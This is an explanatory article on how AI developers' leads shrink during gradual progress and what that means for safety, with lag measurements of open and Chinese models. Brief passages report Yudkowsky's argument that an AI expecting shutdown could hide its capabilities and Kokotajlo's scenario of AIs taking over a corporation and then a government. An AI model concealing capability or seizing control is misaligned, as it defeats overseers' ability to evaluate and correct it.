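# How AI Leads Shrink When Progress Is Gradual, and What That Means for Safety

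## What a lead is, and what gradual progress changes

In artificial intelligence (AI), a lead is the distance between the developer with the most capable systems and the developers behind it. The most capable systems at a given date form the frontier. A developer at the frontier is a leader, and one that reaches the same capability later is a follower. Most people state a lead in time. If a follower needs eight months to reach what the leader has now, the leader has a time lead of eight months. A lead can also be a stock, meaning the leader's current advantage in ideas, capability or computing power, however long a follower would need to match it.

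One argument for why leads matter to safety is that a developer far ahead can slow down and check its systems without being overtaken, while a developer with close rivals cannot. This argument is more convincing if AI jumps from weak to overwhelmingly powerful within a single project than if it improves in many steps over several years, because gradual progress gives followers time to copy, buy, hire or steal much of what the leader has.

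Almost all current AI systems are neural networks. A developer trains one by running it over vast amounts of data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, the weights, until the outputs are good. Training is expensive, but copying the finished weights costs next to nothing, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, comes mainly from specialised chips. *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ranks access to those chips as the most important ingredient of AI development.

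### Three different leads

"The lead" may mean one company's lead over its nearest rival, the United States' lead over China, or the lead of closed models over open-weight ones. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access to the models. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

The United States could be far ahead of China while its own leading companies are almost level with each other. After the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. By that count, each of those American companies had two to four close domestic rivals, however far behind China was.

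The two leads also belong to different people. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sorted possible responses to dangerous AI by how much time each would free for safety work. In one plan, the US government secures one to three years. In another, a leading company can use only its own lead, which he put at two to nine months. No company can take one to three years by itself, because a nearby competitor would pass it first.

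The gap between closed and open models also differs from the gap between America and China, though commentators tend to treat them as the same because Chinese developers often release their weights. American companies have released weights too, and Chinese developers have built on them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the example of Yi-34B in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that this Chinese model had essentially the same architecture as Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, with a few lines of code changed. By 2026 Anthropic thought that Chinese developers were starting to keep their best models private. If so, judging China by the best open-weight model would underestimate its capabilities.

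### Slow takeoff and the sudden jump

Writers on AI use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting at Planned Obsolescence, traces the classic definition to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom measures the speed of takeoff by the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do about any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability. Cotra finds both terms imprecise and prefers to define takeoff by what happens in the world outside the computer.

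Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend), had proposed a test of that kind in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). By this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute over Christiano's view on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That is annual growth of a little under 3%, compared with about 19% during a four-year doubling and 100% during a one-year doubling. So Christiano's slow takeoff includes a period in which the world economy grows nearly seven times as fast as it does now. The test depends only on the order of the doublings, so a takeoff can count as slow whether powerful AI arrives in two years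 or in forty.

He starts from the observation that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody can build a merely very powerful AI before anyone can build an incredibly powerful one. The worse version would be almost as useful, so people who want useful machines will build it and sell it. He also makes the argument in terms of money. If a project can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half that sum and train an AI that would merely transform the economy, since the profits in the meantime would be enormous. The important consequence for leads is that other developers would own something nearly as good in the months before any very powerful system is built.

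History gives Christiano's view some support. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, a project that studies past technologies for clues about AI, estimates a low base rate for large technological jumps. Christiano concedes the best-known exception, nuclear weapons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone, denies that the worse version would be almost as useful. He argues that an earlier system may contain 95% of the ideas in a later one but have far less than 10% of its effect. Chimpanzee brains share most of the human brain's design, but chimpanzees don't build spaceships. Similarly, a small change in a nuclear pile's design can raise the average number of fissions each fission triggers from 0.999 to 1.001, which turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows exponentially. Yudkowsky mainly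 expects economic growth to stay ordinary until an AI crosses some such threshold, and everyone to die soon afterwards, so the economy never doubles within four years.

He also doubts that intermediate systems would show up in economic statistics even if they existed. Regulators can hold back a self-driving car for years, and an AI that expected its operators to switch it off could hide how capable it had become. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its growth is smooth, but the year it goes from 5 to 15 produces only a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society.

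Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas companies select their systems for usefulness every day and so will not leave a huge, easy improvement unused for long. Alexander came away persuaded that the example should not carry much weight. The disagreement was one of degree, though, since Alexander reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

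If Yudkowsky is right, the first project over the threshold has no peers and may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough for one actor to dominate all others. If Christiano is right, the runners-up are close behind. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the personal wiki Issawiki, tentatively reconstructs his reasoning. Because the runners-up have AI almost as capable as the leader's, they can resist it with some success, and they soon reach the leader's current level, although the leader has moved further on by then. The same notes describe a case in which this reasoning would fail. AI might improve gradually until it is somewhat below human level and then jump, leaving the runners-up with good systems of the old kind that might be of little help against the new kind.

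### Gradual progress can still be fast

"Slow" is an unfortunate word for Christiano's picture because it confuses speed with continuity. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes the two. Speed is how quickly capabilities improve. Continuity is whether they improve along a predictable curve or in jumps, and so, as CeSIA puts it, how much surprise there is. Progress can be fast and continuous, with every step visible in advance but very little time between steps, or slow and discontinuous, with long quiet periods and an occasional shock.

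In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares fast and continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. He was writing about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. This transition would be gradual by Christiano's standard, even though it would take only about four years.

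The value of a time lead therefore depends on how fast AI is progressing. If Davidson's three years passed at an even pace, a six-month lead would be the difference between AI that can do 60% of jobs and AI that can do about 73%. That is a large commercial advantage, but it is much less clear that it would let one country dominate another. If progress were faster, the same six months would mean a much larger gap in capability. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that a leading country probably would gain a decisive strategic advantage if six months in AI translated into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. Aschenbrenner describes a scenario close to that extreme in Situational Awareness. He thought that in a rapid "intelligence explosion", when AI systems do the work of improving AI, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, so a lead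 of months might decide everything.

CeSIA treats the concentration of power among developers as another separate property, which it calls polarity. Slow takeoff tends to leave several developers at comparable levels, because followers have time to catch up, while fast takeoff tends to favour whoever moves first. But a leader could pull away even without a jump in capabilities if its systems sped up its research more than its followers' systems sped up theirs.

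### The claim that a lead buys safety

The safety argument for having one developer in front is that a developer well ahead of its rivals can take the time to work carefully on safety without being overtaken. When developers are level, none of them can take that time, because each expects the others to pull ahead if it slows down.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected that a leader might have to pause for something like six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to gain more assurance about its systems, or else devote a large part of its compute to alignment research. A leader with a "healthy lead" can "cash in" part of it to do this. He contrasted a lead of two years with a lead of two months, which he saw as leaving no margin for safety.

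Anthropic made a related argument in May 2026. It said that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The company wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei had voiced the same worry to ChinaTalk, saying that his support for chip export controls did not conflict with his concern about a race, because he was worried about a race between equally matched countries.

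Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to hold back, which is a reason to check its reasoning carefully. Its argument also has the same gap as Aschenbrenner's. Both argue for a national lead, but an American company also faces pressure from other American companies. A lead over China can protect a careful company from competitive pressure only if something also restrains its domestic rivals.

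The claim also assumes that a leader would spend its spare time on safety, and that the time would be long enough to learn something useful. Both assumptions matter only if the lead lasts. If followers keep a steady pace during the six-month pause, a developer 24 months ahead ends it 18 months ahead, while a developer two months ahead ends it four months behind. A developer that is 12 months ahead today, but loses half of that to copying before the dangerous systems arrive, has six months left at that point and no lead after the pause. The outcome therefore depends on how much lead remains when those systems arrive and how much followers gain during the pause, and neither can be read from the size of today's lead. A lead measured in months can also change just because progress speeds up, an effect that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has modelled. There is not much slack to begin with. Anthropic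 estimated the American lead over China only as "at least several months", and called such estimates uncertain.

Followers have several ways to shorten that time. They can copy a leader's methods, from publications or by studying its products, and repeat the work for less money once somebody has shown what succeeds. They can train their models on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) or start from another developer's open-weight model. They can hire the leader's staff, who bring what they know, and buy or rent the same chips, as far as export controls and the gaps in them allow. They, or a government behind them, can also steal secrets or model weights. Aschenbrenner feared theft most because he thought a state that stole an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion and reach superintelligence first by taking fewer precautions than the developer it stole from.

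## Why a time lead shrinks as progress speeds up

A time lead can shrink even if copying, hiring and theft get no easier, because when everyone progresses faster, a follower needs fewer months to cover the same distance. Kokotajlo reached this conclusion by correcting his own 2019 argument that a leader could keep its lead through a gradual takeoff and end up able to dominate the world. He withdrew that argument in January 2021 because he had mixed up two ways of measuring a lead.

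### The 2019 argument

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of a gradual transition, which he called a soft takeoff. He had heard Christiano say that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo disagreed with the many people who concluded from this that no single project could dominate because others would always be close behind. He put the chance that one project (or one AI) would gain the ability to dominate at 30% or more.

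He started from military history, claiming that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would have beaten the whole world of 1910. He concluded that a thirty-year lead was enough for a decisive strategic advantage in the industrial era. By his reasoning, if progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough.

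No country actually got thirty years ahead. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep its secrets better, because an entire economy leaks far more than one organisation and because the project would need secrecy for only a few years. He expected leaks and spying to become only a little more common while research sped up enormously, since the people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. He also doubted that a lack of income would force a project to sell its secrets. DeepMind, an AI company, was then losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept paying.

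He also answered the claim that a project could pull ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. The leader can use everything others publish plus the ideas it keeps secret, so it has more ideas to work with than anyone else, even if it discovers far fewer than everyone else put together.

In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" while one of them is a year ahead, and leaks cut that lead to six months midway through the takeoff. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. But a speedup of 10 to 100 times would make six months equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, so unless he meant a faster pace, the lead reaches his thirty-year threshold only in the upper part of that range.

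### The retraction

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, recommended leaving his own post out of a collective review of the best 2019 writing on the forum LessWrong. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) during a soft takeoff. But he had mistakenly claimed that a leader could hold such a lead for several years, because he had conflated a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time.

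Suppose a follower gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, so the leader is three years ahead. If the follower's pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that the follower lacks.

Kokotajlo explained this with a toy model in which several projects discover ideas. A project can share an idea, which makes it available to everybody, or hoard it, in which case other projects must discover it themselves to get it. Each project progresses at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use.

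If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leader starts with more ideas and finds new ones faster, so its lead in ideas grows while its time lead stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

Real projects share many ideas, so he supposed that the leader discovers 10% of its ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public discoveries. Most of the acceleration then comes from public discoveries, which speed up the leader and its rival equally. The leader's advantage in ideas still grows slightly, but its time lead shrinks dramatically.

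Finally, he considered a takeoff in which a single corporation initially does 30% of the strategically relevant research. He thought this would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, but he did not calculate it.

The lead needed for dominance also shrinks as progress speeds up. If it shrinks at the same rate as the actual lead, a leader that was too close to its rivals before the takeoff is still too close during it. For example, a project might be three years ahead when dominance requires a thirty-year lead. When everyone moves ten times faster, the project is 0.3 years ahead and dominance requires three years. This is why Kokotajlo wrote that holding a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century, at least for a leader that produces only a small fraction of general progress.

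One reader replied that the flaw did not refute the post's main claim, that soft takeoff can still lead to a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo agreed, but he thought the argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress is distributed, the harder this automatic effect makes it for any one project to dominate.

### A formula for the time lead

Kokotajlo did not give a formula, but a simple one follows if stocks of ideas grow exponentially. The numbers here are illustrations and not estimates of any real lead. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's stock, and both stocks grow at rate g. After a time T, the follower's stock is e^(gT) times as large as it was. It matches the stock that the leader has today when e^(gT) = R, so

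T = ln R / g.

If R is 1.5 and the stocks double every year, the time lead is 7.0 months. If they double every three months, the same ratio gives a lead of about 1.8 months. The leader would need about five times the follower's stock to be seven months ahead at the faster pace.

A time lead survives an acceleration only if the ratio grows, which depends on what causes the acceleration. If each project speeds up through its own ideas, the leader speeds up first, and the ratio rises just enough to keep the time lead constant, as with the two cars. If public discoveries speed up all projects together, the ratio doesn't rise and the time lead shrinks.

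The time lead can fall even while the leader's advantage in number of ideas grows. Suppose the leader has 150 ideas and the follower has 100. The leader then gains 900 more, including 90 that it discovers itself and keeps secret, while the follower gains only the 810 public ones. The leader now has 1,050 ideas and the follower has 910. The difference has grown from 50 ideas to 140, but the ratio has dropped from 1.5 to 1.15. If stocks of ideas double every year, the time lead has fallen from 7.0 months to 2.5.

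Over a longer period the starting stocks stop mattering, and a follower ends up with 90% as many ideas as a leader that hoards 10% of its new ones. If the leader hoards 30%, the follower ends up with 70%, so the leader has 1.43 times as many. These figures favour the leader, because they assume that the follower never discovers any of the hoarded ideas itself. A 43% advantage hardly looks like enough to dominate the world, so Kokotajlo's judgement about the 30% case seems to require the leader's share to grow during the takeoff. To have four times the follower's stock, a leader would need to discover and hoard three quarters of its new ideas.

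The result is different if followers reproduce every idea, however secret, after a fixed delay. With a delay of six months, the follower has at least everything the leader had six months ago, so the time lead can't exceed six months. Faster progress doesn't shorten this lead, but it does increase the leader's advantage in ideas. The leader has up to 1.4 times the follower's stock of ideas if stocks double every year, and up to four times if they double every three months.

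| Assumption | Ratio and time lead, stocks doubling yearly | Ratio and time lead, stocks doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hoards, ratio starts at 1.5 | 1.5; 7.0 months | 5.1; 7.0 months |
| Ratio stays at 1.5 | 1.5; 7.0 months | 1.5; 1.8 months |
| Leader hoards 10% of its new ideas, in the long run | 1.11; 1.8 months | 1.11; 0.5 months |
| Leader hoards 30% of its new ideas, in the long run | 1.43; 6.2 months | 1.43; 1.5 months |
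| Followers reproduce every idea after six months (upper limit) | 1.4; 6.0 months | 4.0; 6.0 months |

The formula assumes that the follower keeps growing at the same rate until it reaches the leader's current level. But a follower that depends on the leader's ideas would slow down as it ran out of things to copy. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) by giving the follower two sources of progress. Its own research proceeds at speed a, and diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share δ of the remaining capability gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G and a stays constant, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

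The time a follower needs to catch a leader that halts can be much longer than the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up, because 81% of its progress initially comes from diffusion. The six and twelve months come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81% is derived from them rather than measured.

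Gan's model also contains a version of the effect that Kokotajlo had missed. If both sides stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, the capability gap stays the same. But a follower that secretly resumes work after a year catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12, and one that resumes after two years catches up in 5.7 months.

### Objections to the shrinking

One commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that leaks and spying depend mostly on people and social institutions, which may not speed up as much as research does. If so, hoarding ideas gets easier during a takeoff. This resembles the fixed delay, where the time lead holds steady and the leader gets further ahead in ideas. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a factor but wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the time lead. He predicted only that a decisive strategic advantage is probably more likely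 this time than in earlier periods of rapid change.

The objection holds for secrets, but slower leaks don't delay the spread of ideas that are already public. AI may also make theft faster. Even then, some delay would remain. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) points out that a project that can watch everything the leader does still needs time to switch to the better approach.

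Another commenter asked what happens if ideas get harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so the leader will meet the harder ones before anyone else. The same 2022 paper argues that a leader could hit a bottleneck and progress so slowly that others catch up. This is a limited threat to a time lead, because a follower that gets no help and meets the same difficulties in the same order also slows down when it reaches them, and so stays the same number of months behind. The follower catches up only if the leader stops completely or the follower can skip the hard part by copying. When growth is slower, a given ratio also corresponds to more months, since g is smaller.

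The commenter instead suggested that each capability would have its own early burst of easy progress, so projects that pursued different capabilities would end up with different strengths. One of them might have an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability without being ahead in general, which a model with one stock of ideas cannot represent.

Christiano objected to the kind of actor Kokotajlo had in mind. He agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. But he did not think a company could do it. A company that sells the use of its inventions can spend the money on more research, so one that hoards them should fall behind its competitors. A company could avoid some of this disadvantage by selling access to a model without revealing how it works. A large country loses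 less by hoarding, because it can trade internally and more of the world's research happens inside its borders.

Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a corporation that takes over the US government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery" rather than war, probably after AIs that it built or bought had taken over the corporation itself.

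The formula also allows a leader's share of progress to keep rising, and AI systems that do research inside one company could cause this. A report by RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that reinforces itself in this way, with capabilities, deployment and reinvestment each strengthening the others.

### What a short lead is worth

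A commenter asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time. He conceded that his model was "a bit janky" and that there was probably a better one based on ideas. If the commenter is right, a time lead can shrink to a few weeks and still be dangerous.

In Gan's scenario, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of this distance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. The follower's six-month lag equals about 6% of the distance at the start, but near the end a lead of just three months equals half of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues on other grounds that AI research labour could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At that average pace,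 six months would bring more than five years of progress.

The leader might not be able to use such an advantage in time. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* argues that a small lead usually isn't decisive, noting that nuclear weapons did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union. It adds that even a project able to hack into a rival's system would need time to gain full control of it. Aschenbrenner is more confident, arguing in *Situational Awareness* that robot factories could give the leader both better weapons and far more of them, and that older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". But if rivals are only weeks behind, his argument works only if the time lead lasts or if factories go up much faster than he suggests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that nobody has a decisive strategic advantage unless they control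 their own AI, and that an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely.

People doing safety work have to run experiments, study failures and check one another's results, which takes calendar time however fast AI capability advances. Gan assumes that safety knowledge accumulates at a constant rate per month, and that each addition reduces the danger by the same proportion. At any given level of capability, a year of safety work removes nearly two thirds of the danger. Three months removes a little under a quarter, even during the three months in which the leader covers half the distance. Gan's equations allow stronger AI to make safety research more productive, which would make a short lead more useful, but the calibration leaves that effect out.

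## How far behind followers are

Several organisations measured how far open-weight and Chinese models were behind the American frontier in 2025 and 2026. Most of their results fall between three and eight months, and much of the spread comes from differences in how they measured.

### How to calculate a lag

A follower's lag in months is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's score on some test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures lags this way using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. Epoch AI estimates that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

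For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch scored it at 151.6. The frontier had been at about 150 since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or five months, behind at release. The lag grows by a day every day until followers release a better model. If no better open model had appeared by 28 May, the lag would have reached 191 days.

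These scores are estimates, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. To allow for the uncertainty, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as matching an older frontier model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule favors followers. If Kimi K2.6 counted as matching every model released before 5 February 2026, for example, its lag at release would drop from 153 days to 74.

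Epoch applied the rule to every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six months therefore looks like the better estimate.

### The measurements

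Two government bodies have also published estimates of the lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and it published its first public estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models in several fields. It reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May (CAISI, 2026), and then on a model from another Chinese company in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

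Epoch AI has measured how far open models lag on particular skills as well as on overall capability. Its *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies, includes lags for cyber skills and for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The newest figures are from 3 December 2026, when Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models had taken to reach earlier frontier scores.

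| Date | Source and subject | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, open against closed models | Average time to match each frontier score on the ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months in the headline, 3.5 in the method note; 7 points |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI, China against the US | Average daily lag on the ECI since 2023, with scores within one point counting as equal | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
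| May 2026 | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Combined score from benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, open against closed models | Average daily lag on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule; 8 points |
| July 2026 | AISI, cyber skills of open models | Closest earlier closed model on 70 tasks and on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
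| July 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Closest earlier US model on combined scores | About 6 months overall, about 4 in cyber |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, furniture assembly | One benchmark of visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI, cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka, open models | Days needed to reach earlier frontier scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

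Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but the actual lag may not have changed. The earlier estimate had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch calculated the two averages differently. Epoch also warned in October that its estimate was probably too high, because it did not yet have enough test results to score some recent open models.

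On the same index, Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months and open models lag closed ones by three, though the followers are largely the same models. The averages differ partly because Epoch rated Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model of mid-2024. The gap between open and closed models therefore disappeared for a while, whereas the gap between China and the United States never fell below four months. The calculation of the Chinese lag also used a stricter rule for ties.

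Individual lags varied a lot around the average. Epoch AI found that Chinese models took 14 months to match OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023 to May 2024. When Epoch published its figures on Chinese models, none had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Epoch's later scores put Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 ahead of o3. It was released in January 2026, more than nine months after o3.

### How AISI and CAISI tested

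AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally need an expert with at least ten years of security experience. AISI took the 70 tasks from a suite of 96 so that it could compare new models with old ones. Each model had five attempts at each task.

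On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. This was true at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In the second kind of test, a model has to attack a simulated network end to end. In one such network, "The Last Ones", the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. AISI generally ran each model ten times and compared the average number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

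AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has fewer of them. A model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan, and the step count doesn't distinguish the two. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. This matters more for judging how dangerous a model would be in practice than for judging the lag, since every model faced the same networks. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its setup to get their best performance.

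CAISI adapted a method from educational testing, called item response theory, in which examiners estimate how able students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then puts capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In CAISI's May report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

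By the same method, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The cyber result agrees with AISI's result on its narrow tasks, although the two institutes used different tests.

These figures, like the calendar lag in Gan's model, don't predict when a follower will reach today's frontier, and AISI cautioned against reading its result that way. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before those jumps.

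Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, went further than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the frontier. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, the leading models could run any code they chose on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 could do so in none. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

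### Why the figures conflict

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags vary widely by test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its model was about level with US models two months older. The lag was five months on AISI's narrow tasks and eight on CAISI's combined score. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out.

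Percentage scores can make the gap look smaller than it is. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so once the leader is near 100%, followers can nearly match its score while staying months behind overall. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 was within 1.5 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests. But on PortBench, which tests models on rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

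The same lag can also produce a large percentage gap on a test where scores are still rising quickly. On Epoch's furniture test, the best score went from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. If scores rose steadily, a seven-month lag would produce a gap of about 36 percentage points. On a mathematics test that every good model had already mastered, the same lag would produce almost no gap.

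Open models also do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason is that open-model developers work harder at raising scores on public tests, and it warns that its own figures may therefore understate the gap. On PortBench, a private benchmark, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its model between the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. To check whether it had set the models up badly, CAISI reproduced some of the developers' own results. PortBench also uses different tasks from the public coding tests, so secrecy may not explain the whole difference.

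Public release dates also don't account for models that companies have but haven't released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so a follower's lag behind o3 is almost four months longer when measured from the announcement. The released version may have differed from the one announced, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the company had the model before December.

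Followers hold models back too. If the leader keeps a model private for a time h_L before release and the follower does so for h_F, then

true lag = measured lag + h_L − h_F.

For example, if leaders typically wait three months to release a model and followers wait one, a measured lag of five months is actually seven. Nobody has good public data on either delay. Epoch says only that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its estimates may therefore be too low. Comparisons of open models also miss closed Chinese ones, such as Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched in November 2026 without publishing its weights.

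The choice of tests also matters over longer periods. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare all historical models on a single set. Old tests are too easy to distinguish between the newest models, and new tests are too hard to distinguish between the oldest. Methods like CAISI's reduce this problem by estimating each task's difficulty, but they work only if enough models have taken both old and new tests.

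### The reported widening of late 2026

The press first reported that the gap had closed and then, four months later, that it was growing. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models largely by users' preferences. A week later, AISI and CAISI published cyber tests that showed a wide gap, so the headline was true of some skills at most.

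A month earlier, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) had extended the trend in one popular index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. He did not take this date very seriously, because when he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks from the same company, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. Raschka published on the predicted date and put the best open model he listed 93 days behind.

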